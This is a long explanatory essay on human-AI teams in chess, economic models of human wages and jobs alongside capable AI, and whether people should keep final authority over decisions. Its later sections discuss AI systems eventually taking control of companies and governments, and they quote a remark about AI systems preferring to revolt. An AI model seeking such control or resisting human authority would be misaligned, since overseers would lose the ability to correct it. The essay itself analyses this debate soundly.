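One way to find the boundary is to imagine how someone who cared only about the result would divide $1,000 between people's time and AI. They would spend nearly all of it on people in the human period and nearly all of it on AI in the AI period. By this test, the AI period can begin while people can still help a little, because spending the same money on computing would improve the result more.

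Kulveit and Hadshar think a short cyborg period could still matter a lot, because some fields, such as AI research, persuasion and coordination, bring power to whoever is best at them. The order in which AI takes over these fields could change the outcome. If AI became very good at helping groups reach agreements before it could automate AI research, people would have better ways of agreeing on limits by the time progress sped up. If AI automated AI research first, people would face faster progress with the institutions they have now.

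During a field's cyborg period, its most powerful actors are teams that include people, so people can still influence what the strongest systems are used for. Kulveit and Hadshar therefore want people to practise working in such teams early, especially in research on making AI safe. This advice is useful only if the period lasts long enough for people to learn how to take advantage of it. Chess provides the longest record of how long such a period can last.

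### Chess from 1998 to 2017

Garry Kasparov, then world chess champion, lost a match to IBM's computer Deep Blue in 1997. In June 1998, he played a six-game match against Veselin Topalov in León, Spain, in which both players could consult a chess program. Each had an hour per game, and they tied 3–3. Kasparov hoped that the program would prevent blunders and let the players concentrate on strategy.

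It made sense at the time for engines to calculate and grandmasters to plan. In *When machines take over*, the sociologist Anicker (2025) traces how engines changed professional chess, using 271 hours of commentary from top tournaments. The engines of the 1990s followed rules that programmers had written with advice from strong players. They could examine over ten million positions a turn, compared with perhaps 100 for a grandmaster, but they were poor at long-term planning. Grandmasters planned well but couldn't explain their intuitions clearly enough for anyone to program them.

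Between 2005 and 2008, eight online "freestyle" chess tournaments let players use any help they liked. Two American amateurs, Steven Cramton and Stephen Zackery, won the first against a field that included grandmasters. Shoresh and Loewenstein (2025) write in *Modeling the Centaur* that a centaur, a team of humans and engines, always came first, even though engines were already superhuman. The winner of the second tournament is a doubtful case because the entry was built around the supercomputer Hydra, which may have played largely by itself.

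Hydra did less well against Arno Nickel, a German correspondence grandmaster, who won two games and drew the third in a match that lasted many months in 2005. His rating in ordinary chess never rose above 2128, well below grandmaster level. Krakowski and colleagues likewise found no relation between people's results in human tournaments and their results as centaurs. Knowing how to use the engines and having time to do so apparently mattered more than being a great player.

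According to Gwern, the human share of the work was already shrinking. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the engine to check for blunders. Later, players mostly chose among moves the engine suggested. From about 2007, teams increasingly won because a person on the opposing team had made a mistake. Now people mainly prepare the openings. A centaur could still win a tournament by interfering with its engine less than the other centaurs did. In a large freestyle tournament in 2017, an engine came first and the best centaur came third.

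Gwern wrote in 2018 that the centaur era had lasted "barely a decade" in chess and a year at best in Go. The comment became known through a repost, avturchin's *Gwern about centaurs* (2018), whose title attributes to Gwern the claim that no useful human-machine combination will last more than ten years. The title is avturchin's wording, and Gwern's comment gives no such general limit.

Even for chess, a decade seems too short. Anicker thinks people and engines still had complementary strengths until neural-network engines arrived, about 20 years after Deep Blue's victory. According to The Algorithmic Bridge, Gwern had also predicted that people would stop being useful between 2011 and 2020, and that range fits the record better. The estimates differ partly because people seem to have become a liability in games lasting an hour or two well before they did in games lasting months.

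### Correspondence chess today

Hardly anyone wins at correspondence chess any more, although it should give people their best chance to contribute. They have days to think about a move, and the rules allow engines. *Not all draws are the same* (Nickel, 2025) puts draws at around 98% of games in many tournaments. In the 34th World Championship final, which began in December 2024, players had finished 54% of the games by August 2026, and all of those were draws (Tani, 2026, *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner*).

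Organisers have begun testing a scoring system that distinguishes between draws. The player with more material left at the end of a drawn game gets three points, and the opponent gets one. The trial tournament has 13 players and 78 games. At a draw rate of 98%, only one or two games would have a winner.

Jon Edwards won the 32nd World Championship with just two more wins than losses, and one of the wins came from an opponent's clerical error. He had won a North American tournament in 1996 with nine more wins than losses. Edwards (2023) describes in *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* how he used to beat players who had engines. In one game, the engines of the time favoured a line that won a pawn but led to a drawn endgame. Edwards saw this and chose a different endgame, which he won. In 2017 he beat the Russian correspondence champion with a prepared move that seemed at first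 to lose a piece but that an engine confirmed was good.

By the final that began in 2020, this had become much harder. In one game Edwards spent 37 moves getting his opponent to advance one pawn. The next step of his plan would have taken more than 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move, and the rules allow a draw after 50. He tried something else, but the game was still drawn. He blames neural-network engines for the difficulty and thinks such slow manoeuvres may be the main hope human players have left.

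The draws don't prove that people contribute nothing. Both sides have a person and similar engines, so no game tests a team against an engine alone. Chess is also probably a draw if neither side makes a mistake, so when play is nearly free of mistakes, even a very good human partner can add few points. Either way, the person now makes little difference to the result.

Top players mostly agree. Anicker cites Vincent Keymer, then among the world's top 20, who said in 2023 that people could no longer correct engines. A former challenger for the world title was more cautious in 2024. He said that ten years earlier he would have taken on a supercomputer with his own knowledge and an ordinary laptop, but now he wasn't sure he would be any help to the supercomputer.

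### A centaur made of two programs

Shoresh and Loewenstein tested how much a weaker partner could still add. They built a centaur from two chess programs. Maia imitates strong amateur players, and Leela learned only by playing against itself. When the two recommended different moves, a "manager" picked one. Each team played 1,000 games against a third program, Stockfish. The score is the average result per game, counting a win as 1 and a draw as ½.

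In the first experiment, Maia and Leela were about equally strong.

| Who chose the moves | Score |
|---|---|
| Leela alone | 0.352 |
| Maia alone | 0.400 |
| Expert manager, looking one step ahead | 0.478 |
| Expert manager, best result with deeper search | 0.501 |
| Trained manager | 0.544 |
| Oracle | 0.799 |

A manager that picked at random scored somewhere between Leela and Maia, so the gains came from choosing well and not from variety alone.

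The expert manager was a strong version of Stockfish that evaluated both moves. Searching more deeply barely improved its choices, although at the greatest depth it would have scored 0.942 playing alone. Shoresh and Loewenstein attribute this to the manager evaluating each move as if an expert, rather than Maia and Leela, would play the rest of the game. The trained manager had much less chess knowledge and no access to the recommended moves. It learned from game results which partner to choose in which positions.

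The oracle tried both moves against the actual opponent before choosing, which no real player can do. Its score shows that choosing better between the two moves could have won many more games. The score probably overstates how much the human-like partner could contribute, because some of the gain must have come from knowing in advance what mistakes this opponent would make.

Shoresh and Loewenstein then paired the same Maia with three successively stronger versions of Leela, against stronger opponents. The expert and the trained manager both still did better than Leela alone with the weakest version, but neither did with the other two. The oracle still gained a lot by choosing Maia's move on a few occasions, but neither of the realistic managers could identify those occasions.

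No people took part in the experiment. Real teams might do better, because Maia predicts a human player's move only a little more than half the time, and a real centaur can explore a position with the engine instead of just picking one of two moves. But Leela played without looking ahead, so correspondence players' engines are stronger partners than the ones in the experiment. A person also probably could not learn the trained manager's method. When Shoresh and Loewenstein compared the positions in which it chose Maia's move with those in which it chose Leela's, they found only small differences in features that chess players would recognise.

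### Why not just copy the engine?

A reader made the obvious reply to this view in the comments on *We Are the God of the Gaps (a little poem)*, a blog post by the computer scientist Aaronson about machines that outperform people. Someone with full access to the chess engine Stockfish can play as well as it does by copying its moves, and if she improves on even one of them, the team is better than the engine.

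This is true of the best strategy available to her, but a team's results depend on the strategy she actually follows. Gwern answered that centaurs have lost games because someone clicked on the wrong square while copying a move. The reply also assumes that she has all the time she needs. She does in correspondence chess, but in a fast game, or in trading, the engine could have used the seconds she takes. The reply also ignores the cost of her time, and a fair comparison would give the engine extra computing power that costs as much.

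A person who always copies the engine adds nothing. To contribute, she must sometimes overrule it, and she must know when to do so. Suppose she has a better move than the engine in one position out of 1,000. She recognises 90% of those positions, but in 1% of the others she wrongly thinks she has found an improvement. Over 1,000 positions, she will overrule the engine correctly 0.9 times and incorrectly about 10 times. Because the opportunities are so rare, even with this accuracy she would break even only if her average correct override gained 11 times as much as her average incorrect one lost.

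Such opportunities do exist. *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn't need to be)* discusses positions in which the engine relies on a material advantage that beginners can see can't be turned into a win. In Go, researchers trained a program to beat a superhuman system with a strategy that people can easily defeat. A human partner might have protected the system from that attack, which makes Gwern's estimate of a "year at best" for Go less certain.

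The physicist Joseph Conlon, another reader of Aaronson's post, argued that people also help when two engines disagree. He would trust Stockfish in open positions, where tactics decide the game, because it calculates more concrete variations, and Leela in closed positions, where long-term plans matter more. Choosing between engines this way is a real skill, but the trained manager in Shoresh and Loewenstein's experiment did the same job without a person.

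Gwern's own claim that an agent can always behave like a tool has the same weakness as the reply about copying, because an extra option helps only if one knows when not to use it. But an agent can get better at this through millions of practice games, while a person's judgement improves slowly and the engine she has to judge keeps changing.

### What chess cannot show

Every chess player has the same goal, so a human can help an engine only by finding better moves. Most work has no single agreed goal. A town planning a bypass has to weigh shorter journeys against noise, cost and the loss of a wood, and being better at planning doesn't settle how much each should count. The people who decide that are contributing something even if AI does all of the planning. It isn't clear whether this belongs to the cyborg period or the AI period in Kulveit and Hadshar's scheme.

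Chess also has clear results, so people could tell when they had stopped helping. Anicker expects AI to take over more slowly in fields such as journalism, where skill is harder to measure and people can argue for longer about who is better. People in those fields may keep their roles after they have stopped being useful, or lose them while they are still useful. Nobody can practise surgery or diplomacy as easily as an engine practises chess, which may lengthen the cyborg period in those fields without making it permanent.

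When a reader objected that one can't generalise from games like chess and Go to everything people do, Gwern replied that Kasparov and the economist Tyler Cowen had done so while the centaurs were winning. His complaint about them is fair, but the centaurs' later failure in chess is limited evidence about other work for the same reason that their early success was never good evidence that teams would last.

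People kept playing chess after they could no longer help the engines. Entries to the preliminary stage of the correspondence world championship rose by 23% in 2026, according to Tani. Ordinary professional chess has larger audiences and more prize money than before, which Anicker partly credits to engines. Broadcasts now show a bar with the engine's evaluation, so viewers who couldn't otherwise follow a grandmaster game can see at once when someone has blundered. The players learn openings from engines and often don't fully understand the moves they have memorised.

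Anicker thinks people kept their place in chess because spectators care about the players' effort, nerves and mistakes. He doesn't expect this to protect radiologists, whose patients mainly want an accurate diagnosis.

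## The view that people will stay in demand beside stronger AI

Even if Gwern is right that people will stop improving what AI does, some economists think employers might still hire people whom AI outperforms at every task. AI needs computing power, and as long as computing power is scarce, using it for one job means giving up another. *Five misunderstandings about AI's labor impacts* compares this to trade between countries. Rich countries can make things more efficiently than poor ones but still gain by buying from them.

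This view rests on the economist David Ricardo's principle of comparative advantage. A person has a comparative advantage in a task if she gives up less by doing it than the AI would, even if the AI is better at it.

### A comparative advantage example

Imagine a company that sells engineering analyses and also has to write letters to its customers.

| | Analyses per hour | Letters per hour | Analyses given up per letter |
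|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 60 | 30 | 2 |
| Person | 1 | 6 | 1/6 |

The AI is faster than the person at both analyses and letters. Analyses sell for $5 each, and the company can sell as many as it produces, so an hour of computing is worth $300. Each letter takes the AI two minutes, which costs the company $10 in lost sales. In an hour, the person can write six letters, which saves 12 minutes of computing worth $60. The company gains by hiring her at any wage below $60 an hour.

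Now suppose the price of computing falls from $300 an hour to $15, because companies have built so many data centres that only less valuable uses are left. An analysis then costs 25 cents and a letter 50 cents. The person still has a comparative advantage in letters, but an hour of her work saves the company only $3 of computing. If she needs $12 an hour for food and rent, she can't live on what the company would pay her.

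Her $3 still buys six letters or 12 analyses, as $60 did before. She is poorer only when she buys things that cheap computing doesn't make cheaper. Food and housing may be among them, because both need land.

Land is central to the argument of Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can replace people in every kind of work. Barnett starts from a standard model in which a worker earns what one more worker would add to output:

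wage = a · A · L^(a−1) · K^b

L is the number of workers, K is the amount of capital such as factories and roads, and A is the level of technology. The exponents a and b are both below 1. If a is 0.6 and AI increases the workforce 100-fold while nothing else changes, wages fall by 84%. More capital and better technology can offset the fall, and Barnett thinks they may for many years. But investment can't create much more land, and he expects technological progress to slow eventually.

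When all workers are human, wages can't stay below subsistence because the workforce would shrink. AI workers only have to earn enough to pay for their energy and hardware, so their wages could stay below what a person needs. Barnett guesses that human wages have a 1 in 3 chance of falling below subsistence within 20 years and a 2 in 3 chance within 100 years. People could still live well on dividends or welfare payments.

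In *We Won't be Missed*, the economist Pascual Restrepo (2025) reaches a more hopeful result about total wages. He imagines workers who set up a zone without AI and produce what they did before. If computing and human skill are the only scarce resources, they can always do this, so workers as a whole can't end up earning less than they did before AGI. The argument fails if the zone has to compete with AI companies for land. Restrepo expects AI to help increase the supply of land and energy. He shows that even if it didn't, wages and income from land would still rise in total, though that would be little help to a worker who rents her home.

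Comparative advantage therefore shows that trade between people and AI can benefit both, but it doesn't guarantee that wages will stay above any given level. *On comparative advantage and AGI* adds that it doesn't guarantee enough jobs either. A well-known popular defence of the idea, Noahpinion's *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, claims only that people could always have plentiful, high-paying jobs, not that they will.

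### Ide and Talamàs's model of firms

Comparative advantage explains why a company might hire people as well as AI, but not how they would work together. Ide and Talamàs (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy*, start with firms that have no AI. Each person has a level of knowledge z between 0 and 1, which is the share of problems she can solve. Less knowledgeable people become workers, who try each problem first. When they fail, they ask a more knowledgeable "solver". Each request takes up a fraction h of the solver's time, so one solver can support this many workers:

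n(z) = 1 / (h(1 − z))

If h is ½, a solver can support five workers who each solve 60% of their problems, or ten who each solve 80%.

Ide and Talamàs then add AI with a fixed level of knowledge. Autonomous AI can work on problems by itself, as a "co-worker", or advise someone, as a "co-pilot". Non-autonomous AI can only advise. Even a very knowledgeable AI could be non-autonomous, because of technical limits or because regulation requires a person to do the work.

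When AI is autonomous, every human solver knows at least as much as the AI, and the people working under solvers know no more than the AI. The most knowledgeable people supervise AI workers. If the AI is advanced enough, it advises the least knowledgeable people, and human solvers help the workers in between. Non-autonomous AI also advises the least knowledgeable people, but everyone else works in firms without AI.

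The table shows wages in Ide and Talamàs's main numerical example, where h is ½ and people's knowledge is spread evenly from 0 to 1. A wage of 1 equals the value of one solved problem.

| | Least knowledgeable person's wage | Most knowledgeable person's wage |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.36 | 1.58 |
| Autonomous AI that solves 42.5% of problems | 0.27 | 2.00 |
| Autonomous AI that solves 85% | 0.43 | 2.00 |
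| Non-autonomous AI that solves 85% | 0.85 | Below 1.58 |

With the weaker autonomous AI, everyone with knowledge above 0.48 gains. With the stronger one, people below 0.63 or above 0.95 gain, while those in between lose. The top expert does well because she can leave routine problems to about 13 AI workers and spend her time on the ones they can't solve. The least knowledgeable people do best with non-autonomous AI, because it can't compete with them for work and its advice is free, since the spare computing has no other use. Total output is higher when AI is autonomous, so a government that restricted autonomy would give up some output for more equality.

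Ide and Talamàs use the distinction to explain an apparent conflict in the evidence. Experiments with AI assistants usually find that the least skilled people benefit most. But after ChatGPT's release, job advertisements for low-level office work fell, while those for executives rose. The experiments tested co-pilots, but firms may have been treating AI as a basic co-worker.

The expert gains only if she can solve some problems that the AI can't. When Ide and Talamàs assume the AI can solve every problem, the most knowledgeable people lose too. Their finding that experts gain therefore doesn't apply to AI that is better at every task.

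### When computing is cheap

The results so far assume there are more problems worth solving than people and computers can handle. *The Economics of Superabundant AI* (Garicano, 2025) applies the same model to the case where there is more computing than problems. Some computers then stand idle, so the price of computing falls to zero, and the income goes to whoever controls something that is still scarce.

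If an autonomous AI can solve 80% of 1,000 problems worth $100 each, it produces $80,000. That money goes to whoever owns the problems, such as a firm that already has the customers. A person who can solve 95% of the problems can still earn money from those the AI can't solve, but someone who can solve only 60% has nothing to offer.

If the same AI is just as skilled but non-autonomous, each problem also needs a person's judgement, signature or physical action. Firms then have to compete for people, so the income goes to workers. Wages become more equal because even less skilled workers have excellent free advice. This holds only if there are more problems than people to handle them. Otherwise people would have to compete for problems, and the owners could keep more of the income.

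Garicano also considers whether firms would find new problems for the idle computers. Someone has to turn a vague need into a task that AI can attempt by specifying it, supplying data, checking the result and making it safe to pay for. In the example, AI produces an average of $80 per problem. Firms won't prepare new problems if each costs $90 to prepare, but if each costs $50, they will keep preparing them until computing is scarce again and earns $30 per problem.

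Garicano concludes that people could become redundant, as horses did, only if AI is autonomous, there is more computing than work for it, and new problems cost too much to prepare. But avoiding this outcome doesn't guarantee a good wage. In the earlier example, computing still cost $15 an hour, yet the letter writer couldn't live on her pay.

### Bottlenecks and radiology

People can also stay in demand because a process is held back by its least automated step. *How AI Could Benefit Workers, Even If It Displaces Most Jobs* (Jones, 2026) gives the example of corn. Machines have made harvesting so efficient that corn costs about 10 cents a pound at the farm, but a pound of corn chips costs about $4. Much of the difference pays for transport, processing, packaging and shops, where people still do many of the tasks.

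Jones concludes that workers should hope AI is much better than they are at the tasks it takes over. If it is only slightly better, they lose their jobs and prices hardly fall. If it is vastly better, those tasks become almost free, which leaves people more money to spend on things that still need human work.

Gwern uses arithmetic similar to Jones's but reaches the opposite conclusion. He sees the rising relative cost of the person who approves an AI's work as a reason to remove her, while Jones would see it as a reason she could earn more. Who is right depends on whether the firm can do without her approval.

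Radiology is the usual example of a job that has survived AI. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists, and within about a year AI was beating radiologists on some benchmarks. Yet Garicano reported in 2025 that demand and wages for radiologists were at all-time highs. According to Econlib's *AI and comparative advantage*, radiologists don't just read scans but also talk to patients, coordinate with other doctors and judge whether an abnormality needs treatment. Serôdio argues in *Even superhuman AI may not replace jobs* that separating these tasks would cost more than leaving them together.

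Radiology shows that AI can beat people at an important task without replacing them, but not what would happen if AI could do the whole job. Garicano treats radiology AI as non-autonomous, partly because legal liability keeps a person involved. Radiologists' wages could also be high for reasons unrelated to AI, such as a shortage of radiologists.

Serôdio gives more general reasons for tasks to stay together. People learn from one task how to do the next, and a mistake in one can ruin the rest. Suppose a product works only if two independent steps both succeed, and a person can raise the second step's success rate from 90% to 95%. She adds 3 percentage points to the overall success rate if the first step succeeds 60% of the time, and almost 5 if AI raises the first step's success rate to 99%. Serôdio accepts that AI will replace the worker once it can do all the tasks more cheaply, but he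 thinks this may happen slowly or never.

### Partial automation as a permanent choice

Firms might also keep people because the last part of a job is too expensive to automate. Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues (2026), in *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration*, argue that partial automation is therefore often the cheapest choice in the long run. Making an AI system more accurate requires more data, training and computing, and each further improvement tends to cost more than the last.

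The following invented figures show the choice for a firm that spends $100,000 a year on visual inspection. For simplicity, they leave out the cost of running the AI.

| Share of work done by AI | Yearly cost of AI | Remaining wages | Total for one firm | Total per firm if 100 share the AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $100,000 | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| 80% | $20,000 | $20,000 | $40,000 | $20,200 |
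| 95% | $60,000 | $5,000 | $65,000 | $5,600 |
| 100% | $300,000 | $0 | $300,000 | $3,000 |

A firm that builds its own system should stop at 80% and pay people to do the rest, even though it could automate everything.

Li and colleagues applied this reasoning to computer vision, the field of AI that interprets images. They identified 420 tasks, across 263 occupations, that it could affect, and asked workers and other experts how accurately each task had to be done. They estimated that firms building systems for their own use would find it worthwhile to automate work that accounts for about 11% of the pay for these tasks. Most of the saving came from partial automation. The figure doesn't mean that AI could replace 11% of all workers, and it doesn't cover language models.

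The share rises sharply if a single system can serve the whole economy, because its users split the development cost. Firms that adopt such a system typically automate all but a small part of the task. In the table, sharing the AI among 100 firms makes full automation the cheapest choice. Li and colleagues still expect collaboration to last, because the final improvements will remain much more expensive than the first. Their argument is plausible for specialised tasks with few users, but weaker for common tasks that one general AI system can do for millions of customers.

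### Can AI automate the bottlenecks too?

Restrepo thinks that AI will eventually take on all bottleneck work, which is work that the economy needs more of in order to keep growing. He suggests energy production, logistics and science as examples. He calls other work, such as crafts or hospitality, "supplementary" because the economy can grow without more of it.

The amount of computing would grow faster than the number of people. If AI did only some of the bottleneck work, as comparative advantage might seem to suggest, the part left to people would hold back everything else, and using some computing there would become worthwhile too. People could still do the same work alongside AI, but they would earn only the value of the computing they saved. Some supplementary work might stay entirely human because wages there were too low to justify automating it.

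Over time, the share of income that goes to workers would approach zero. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs 10^16 to 10^18 operations per second and that the world's computers could eventually perform 10^54. That point may be far away. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) puts the capacity of AI computers in 2025 at about 10^22 operations per second, while eight billion brains would perform at least 8 × 10^25, or 8,000 times as much. The comparison probably overstates the computing needed to replace people, since an AI doesn't have to imitate a whole brain to do a job.

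The same paper disputes Restrepo's assumption that physical and mental tasks are equally hard to automate. Moravec's paradox is the observation that things people find easy, such as walking and handling objects, can require far more computing than things they find hard, such as mathematics. If automating physical bottleneck tasks takes enough computing, people could keep doing those tasks for a long time. People would keep doing them permanently only if computing stopped growing or the tasks were impossible to automate.

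Checking AI's work is another possible bottleneck. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that people will remain valuable as "verifiers of last resort", because mistakes that nobody catches can create liabilities. But it treats people's remaining advantages as precarious, since AI is also getting better at measurement and simulation.

### Demand for some people and demand for most

The comparison with horses is about how many people would still have work. The United States had 27.3 million horses in 1920, but by 1960 only about 3 million horses and mules were left on its farms. The economist Brian Albrecht argues in Economic Forces' *You are not a horse* (2026) that people have an option horses lacked, because when AI makes one thing cheaper, its customers can spend what they save on something else that may involve human work. As manufactured goods became cheaper, for example, Americans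 spent more of their money on services, which pay a larger share of their revenue to workers.

Demand for human labour would disappear only if people stopped buying anything that involved human work at any stage. Albrecht supposes that AI takes over 85% of the economy and that wages make up at least 30% of the rest. Workers would then receive at least 0.15 × 0.30 = 4.5% of all income. He calls this a lower bound, but it holds only if both assumptions are right.

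US workers now receive about two-thirds of national income, according to Jones. If their share fell to 4.5%, the economy would have to grow about 15-fold to keep their total income the same. That isn't impossible with very capable AI. Albrecht is right that a falling share of income doesn't have to mean falling demand for their work. He also takes seriously the economist Philip Trammell's argument that AI will keep inventing products that compete with human services. Similarly, original Coca-Cola's share of the soda market fell from 50% to below 20% as new drinks appeared.

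Zero demand for human work is too strict a test, though, because even a much smaller fall would be a disaster for most workers. Even demand for horses hasn't fallen to zero, since people still keep them for entertainment. *Why I'm worried about job loss* makes this objection to arguments from comparative advantage, which are consistent with people keeping a few leftover tasks at a fraction of today's wages. These arguments also tend to assume that most workers have knowledge that complements AI.

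In Ide and Talamàs's model, everyone who knows less than an autonomous AI becomes unemployed if there is more computing power than problems to use it on. If people's knowledge levels are evenly distributed and the AI can solve 95% of problems, only the top 5% of people have jobs. Hybrid teams would still exist, and their members might be very well paid, but most people wouldn't be in one.

### Work and authority

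These models explain when it pays to employ a person, but not whether that person has any authority over decisions. Waymo employs remote staff, for example, but its cars can reject their suggestions. People can also have authority without doing the work, as when a patient refuses an operation.

Some economists expect people to remain useful precisely because they decide what to do. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2025), in *The Economics of Bicycles for the Mind*, describe a worker who improves a product in rounds. In each round, she has a probability γ of spotting a possible improvement, and each improvement is worth M after costs. The process ends when she fails to spot one, so its expected value is

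V = γM / (1 − γ)

If an AI tool raises M from $10 to $20, a worker with γ = 0.5 gains $10, while one with γ = 0.8 gains $40. Better tools therefore make good judgement more valuable. Agrawal and colleagues add that full automation requires someone to specify that judgement in advance, so firms may become less inclined to automate fully as the tools improve. This assumes that AI doesn't become equally good at spotting improvements.

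*If AI is aligned, human labor may still be needed* makes a related argument about "specification", meaning the choice of what to produce. Even if AI did all the production, people would still have to say what they wanted. The essay finds that, in occupations exposed to AI, jobs that involve a lot of directing and deciding have paid relatively more. Its author calls the findings illustrative, and much of the data predates the wide use of AI agents.

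However, people can want something without being paid to specify it. Customers already influence production by choosing what to buy, and nobody pays them for it. An AI could also learn what people want and write the specification itself. People might then keep authority over the result without having jobs, just as shareholders can control a company they don't work for. Others might have secure, well-paid jobs carrying out an AI's instructions but no power to change those instructions.

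## Should people keep the final say when AI decides better?

Some people think humans should keep authority over important decisions even where AI would decide better. Others think this becomes wrong once it clearly leads to deaths. Both sides assume, at least for the sake of argument, that the AI does decide better. They disagree about what people should be willing to give up for better decisions.

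### Reasons for keeping authority

One reason is that people need to be able to correct mistakes. An AI that does better on average may still have a hidden fault, and if every hospital in a country uses it, the fault will affect them all. Suppose 1,000 patients a year die avoidably when doctors make a certain kind of decision. An AI would reduce this to 600, but with probability p it has an undiscovered fault that would raise the number to 3,000. The table shows the avoidable deaths over 20 years.

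| | AI works properly | AI has the fault |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors keep deciding | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| AI decides, but doctors take over after a year if it is faulty | 12,000 | 22,000 |
| AI decides permanently | 12,000 | 60,000 |

Using the AI saves lives on average if p is below 80% when the doctors can take over again, but only if p is below about 17% when they can't. Being able to take over again is valuable even to someone who cares only about saving lives, and it is a reason to try the AI sooner. The doctors must be able to notice the fault and still be able to do the work, but they don't need a veto over each decision. As the AI builds up a good record, p falls and this reason for human authority becomes weaker.

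On one view, legitimacy would matter even if p were zero, because a government has the right to rule only if the people it governs have authorised it and can replace it. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, compares rule by AI to autocracy. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) reports his argument that people shouldn't give up self-determination even if a central authority could decide more efficiently.

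Rulers have always needed soldiers, officials and taxpayers, who could refuse to cooperate. In *Introducing Intelligence Age*, Dean Ball (2026), who leads OpenAI's Strategic Futures team, warns that if AI can do the work of all three, rulers may no longer need most people's consent. He would accept some loss of security and economic growth to protect individual autonomy, and he wants human institutions to keep directing world affairs.

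However, elected governments already delegate decisions to bodies they expect to decide better. Many let a central bank set interest rates, for example, but the legislature can change the bank's goal or take the power back. Legitimacy is therefore a strong objection to a transfer of power that nobody authorised or nobody can undo, but a weaker one to delegation in general.

People also value running their own lives. An AI might predict better than a person which marriage, city or career would make her happy, but she may still want to choose for herself. Someone who plays chess with an AI partner also usually wants both to play and to win. If the AI's only aim were to win, it might arrange the pieces so that her moves hardly mattered. An AI that took account of everything she wanted would let her play and accept a somewhat worse result.

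This reason is strongest for choices that mainly affect the person making them. It doesn't entitle a surgeon to perform an operation that a machine would do better, because the patient suffers the consequences.

### The self-driving car argument

People who favour handing over such decisions often use the example of driverless cars. In *Scoop*, an Axios report on opinion inside Anthropic, Mills (2026) gives their argument that once statistics show driverless cars are safer than human drivers, it is logical for people to drive much less, or not at all. By the same reasoning, they argue, once AI can demonstrably cure diseases or prevent disasters better than any person, refusing to hand over control is irrational and perhaps unethical.

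Suppose human drivers kill 10,000 people a year in some country, and driverless cars would kill 2,000 on the same roads. Then 8,000 more people die each year that humans keep driving. These deaths are just as bad as deaths in crashes caused by software, but they attract less attention because nobody can tell which of the 10,000 victims would have survived.

The reasons for human authority do little to justify those deaths. Regulators can take a faulty fleet off the road, and a legislature can permit driverless cars and later withdraw permission. A driver may lose something she values, but she still chooses where to go, and her right to run her own life doesn't include a right to put other people at avoidable risk.

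A more modest version of the argument concerns only whether to seek AI's advice. If thousands of lives depended on a chess game, it would be deeply irresponsible to make a good player rely on careful thought alone, without consulting an engine. If AI became equally reliable in other fields, refusing to consult it about important decisions would be irresponsible too. People could still take responsibility for the decisions and choose what to value. They might also keep some human experts to check the AI's work for errors, though strong chess players can now find very few in their engines' play.

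Both versions depend on people being able to tell that the AI is better. People can compare AI and human drivers by counting crashes per mile over millions of miles, but a government facing a new kind of war or pandemic has no similar cases on which to compare AI with people. Good advice about such situations may also be especially hard to automate, since an AI has few results to learn from. The argument is therefore very strong for frequent decisions with measurable results, but much weaker for rare decisions about how to run a country.

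Supporters of handover can reply that nobody has shown that human governments handle new situations well either. This is true, so the lack of a record doesn't by itself favour people. But human governments have familiar weaknesses, and courts, elections and rival governments limit the damage they do. An AI that governed without those limits would have to be much more trustworthy than a human government.

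The most important of these rare decisions may be how much power to give AI. People will have to make it before AI advice is good enough to prevent most serious human errors, and possibly in a hurry. They could, for example, accidentally give power to systems whose goals nobody has properly checked.

### Handing over after long reflection

The blogger Scott Alexander goes further than the car argument. He writes that if people built a godlike AI and were satisfied that it was fully aligned, meaning it had the values they intended, he would rather let it choose its own direction and humanity's. In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) quotes this passage and asks how anyone could ever establish that an AI was benevolent.

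Alexander's position would be hard to reject if people could establish that an AI shared their values and understood the world better than they did. Such an AI would act on those values better than they could, so overruling it would usually make things worse by their own standards. If they valued deciding certain things for themselves, the AI would leave those things to them. Most of the disagreement is therefore about whether people could know that an AI was aligned, and whether one AI could share the values of people who disagree with each other.

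The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano thinks handing control to AI might eventually be acceptable, but only after a very long time. In a 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said it was unlikely that, even in 100 years, he would be happy for people to be thrown aside in favour of machines they had built. Before he could be comfortable with something very different, he would want people to spend a long time living with the technology, talking to one another and working out what they wanted.

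His caution doesn't mean he wants people to rule over AI forever. He said a world with a billion humans and a trillion slaves who would prefer to revolt would be bad. If AI systems have interests of their own, that may be a reason to give them some authority, apart from how well they make decisions.

People may die while society waits to give AI authority, but the wait need not delay driverless cars or new medicines, which people can use without giving AI that authority. Christiano's position would forgo whatever AI could achieve only by governing. That could include preventing wars that human leaders would start, so the loss isn't necessarily small, but nobody can estimate it with much confidence.

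Waiting would also be possible only if competition between companies and countries allowed it. Even a long period of reflection might not produce agreement. People have discussed how to live together for thousands of years and still disagree, although they have never had as much help as AI could provide.

### The dispute of November 2026

In the autumn of 2026, these arguments became a public dispute between AI companies. Dean Ball, an OpenAI executive, gave a lecture at Harvard in October and adapted it into an essay, *The Silent Consensus* (2026), which OpenAI published on November 18 with a note that the views were his own. The "silent consensus" is his term for the AI industry's shared expectation that AI will surpass people and increasingly take control of companies and governments. He told the audience that people in the industry share this view because they think the outcome is inevitable,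 not because they agree that it is good, according to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026).

Ball thinks they have overestimated how quickly AI will displace people. He argued that someone who held the consensus view five or ten years ago, if told what today's AI can do, would probably have predicted much more unemployment and loss of human power than there has been. This is reasonable evidence about the speed of the change but weaker evidence about where it will end. Ball admitted that he could be wrong, and said that if companies run by AI began to beat those run by people, many basic principles of liberalism might have to be abandoned. Barak and Edelman expect human-led firms to survive that competition.

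In an essay published a week before Ball's, the writer Teslo reported that an employee of a large AI company had told her permanent rule by AI was not his preferred outcome, but he saw no alternative once superintelligence existed. He still thought it much better than everyone dying. Teslo objected that she couldn't see what democracy would mean in such a world, or when most of humanity would have consented to it.

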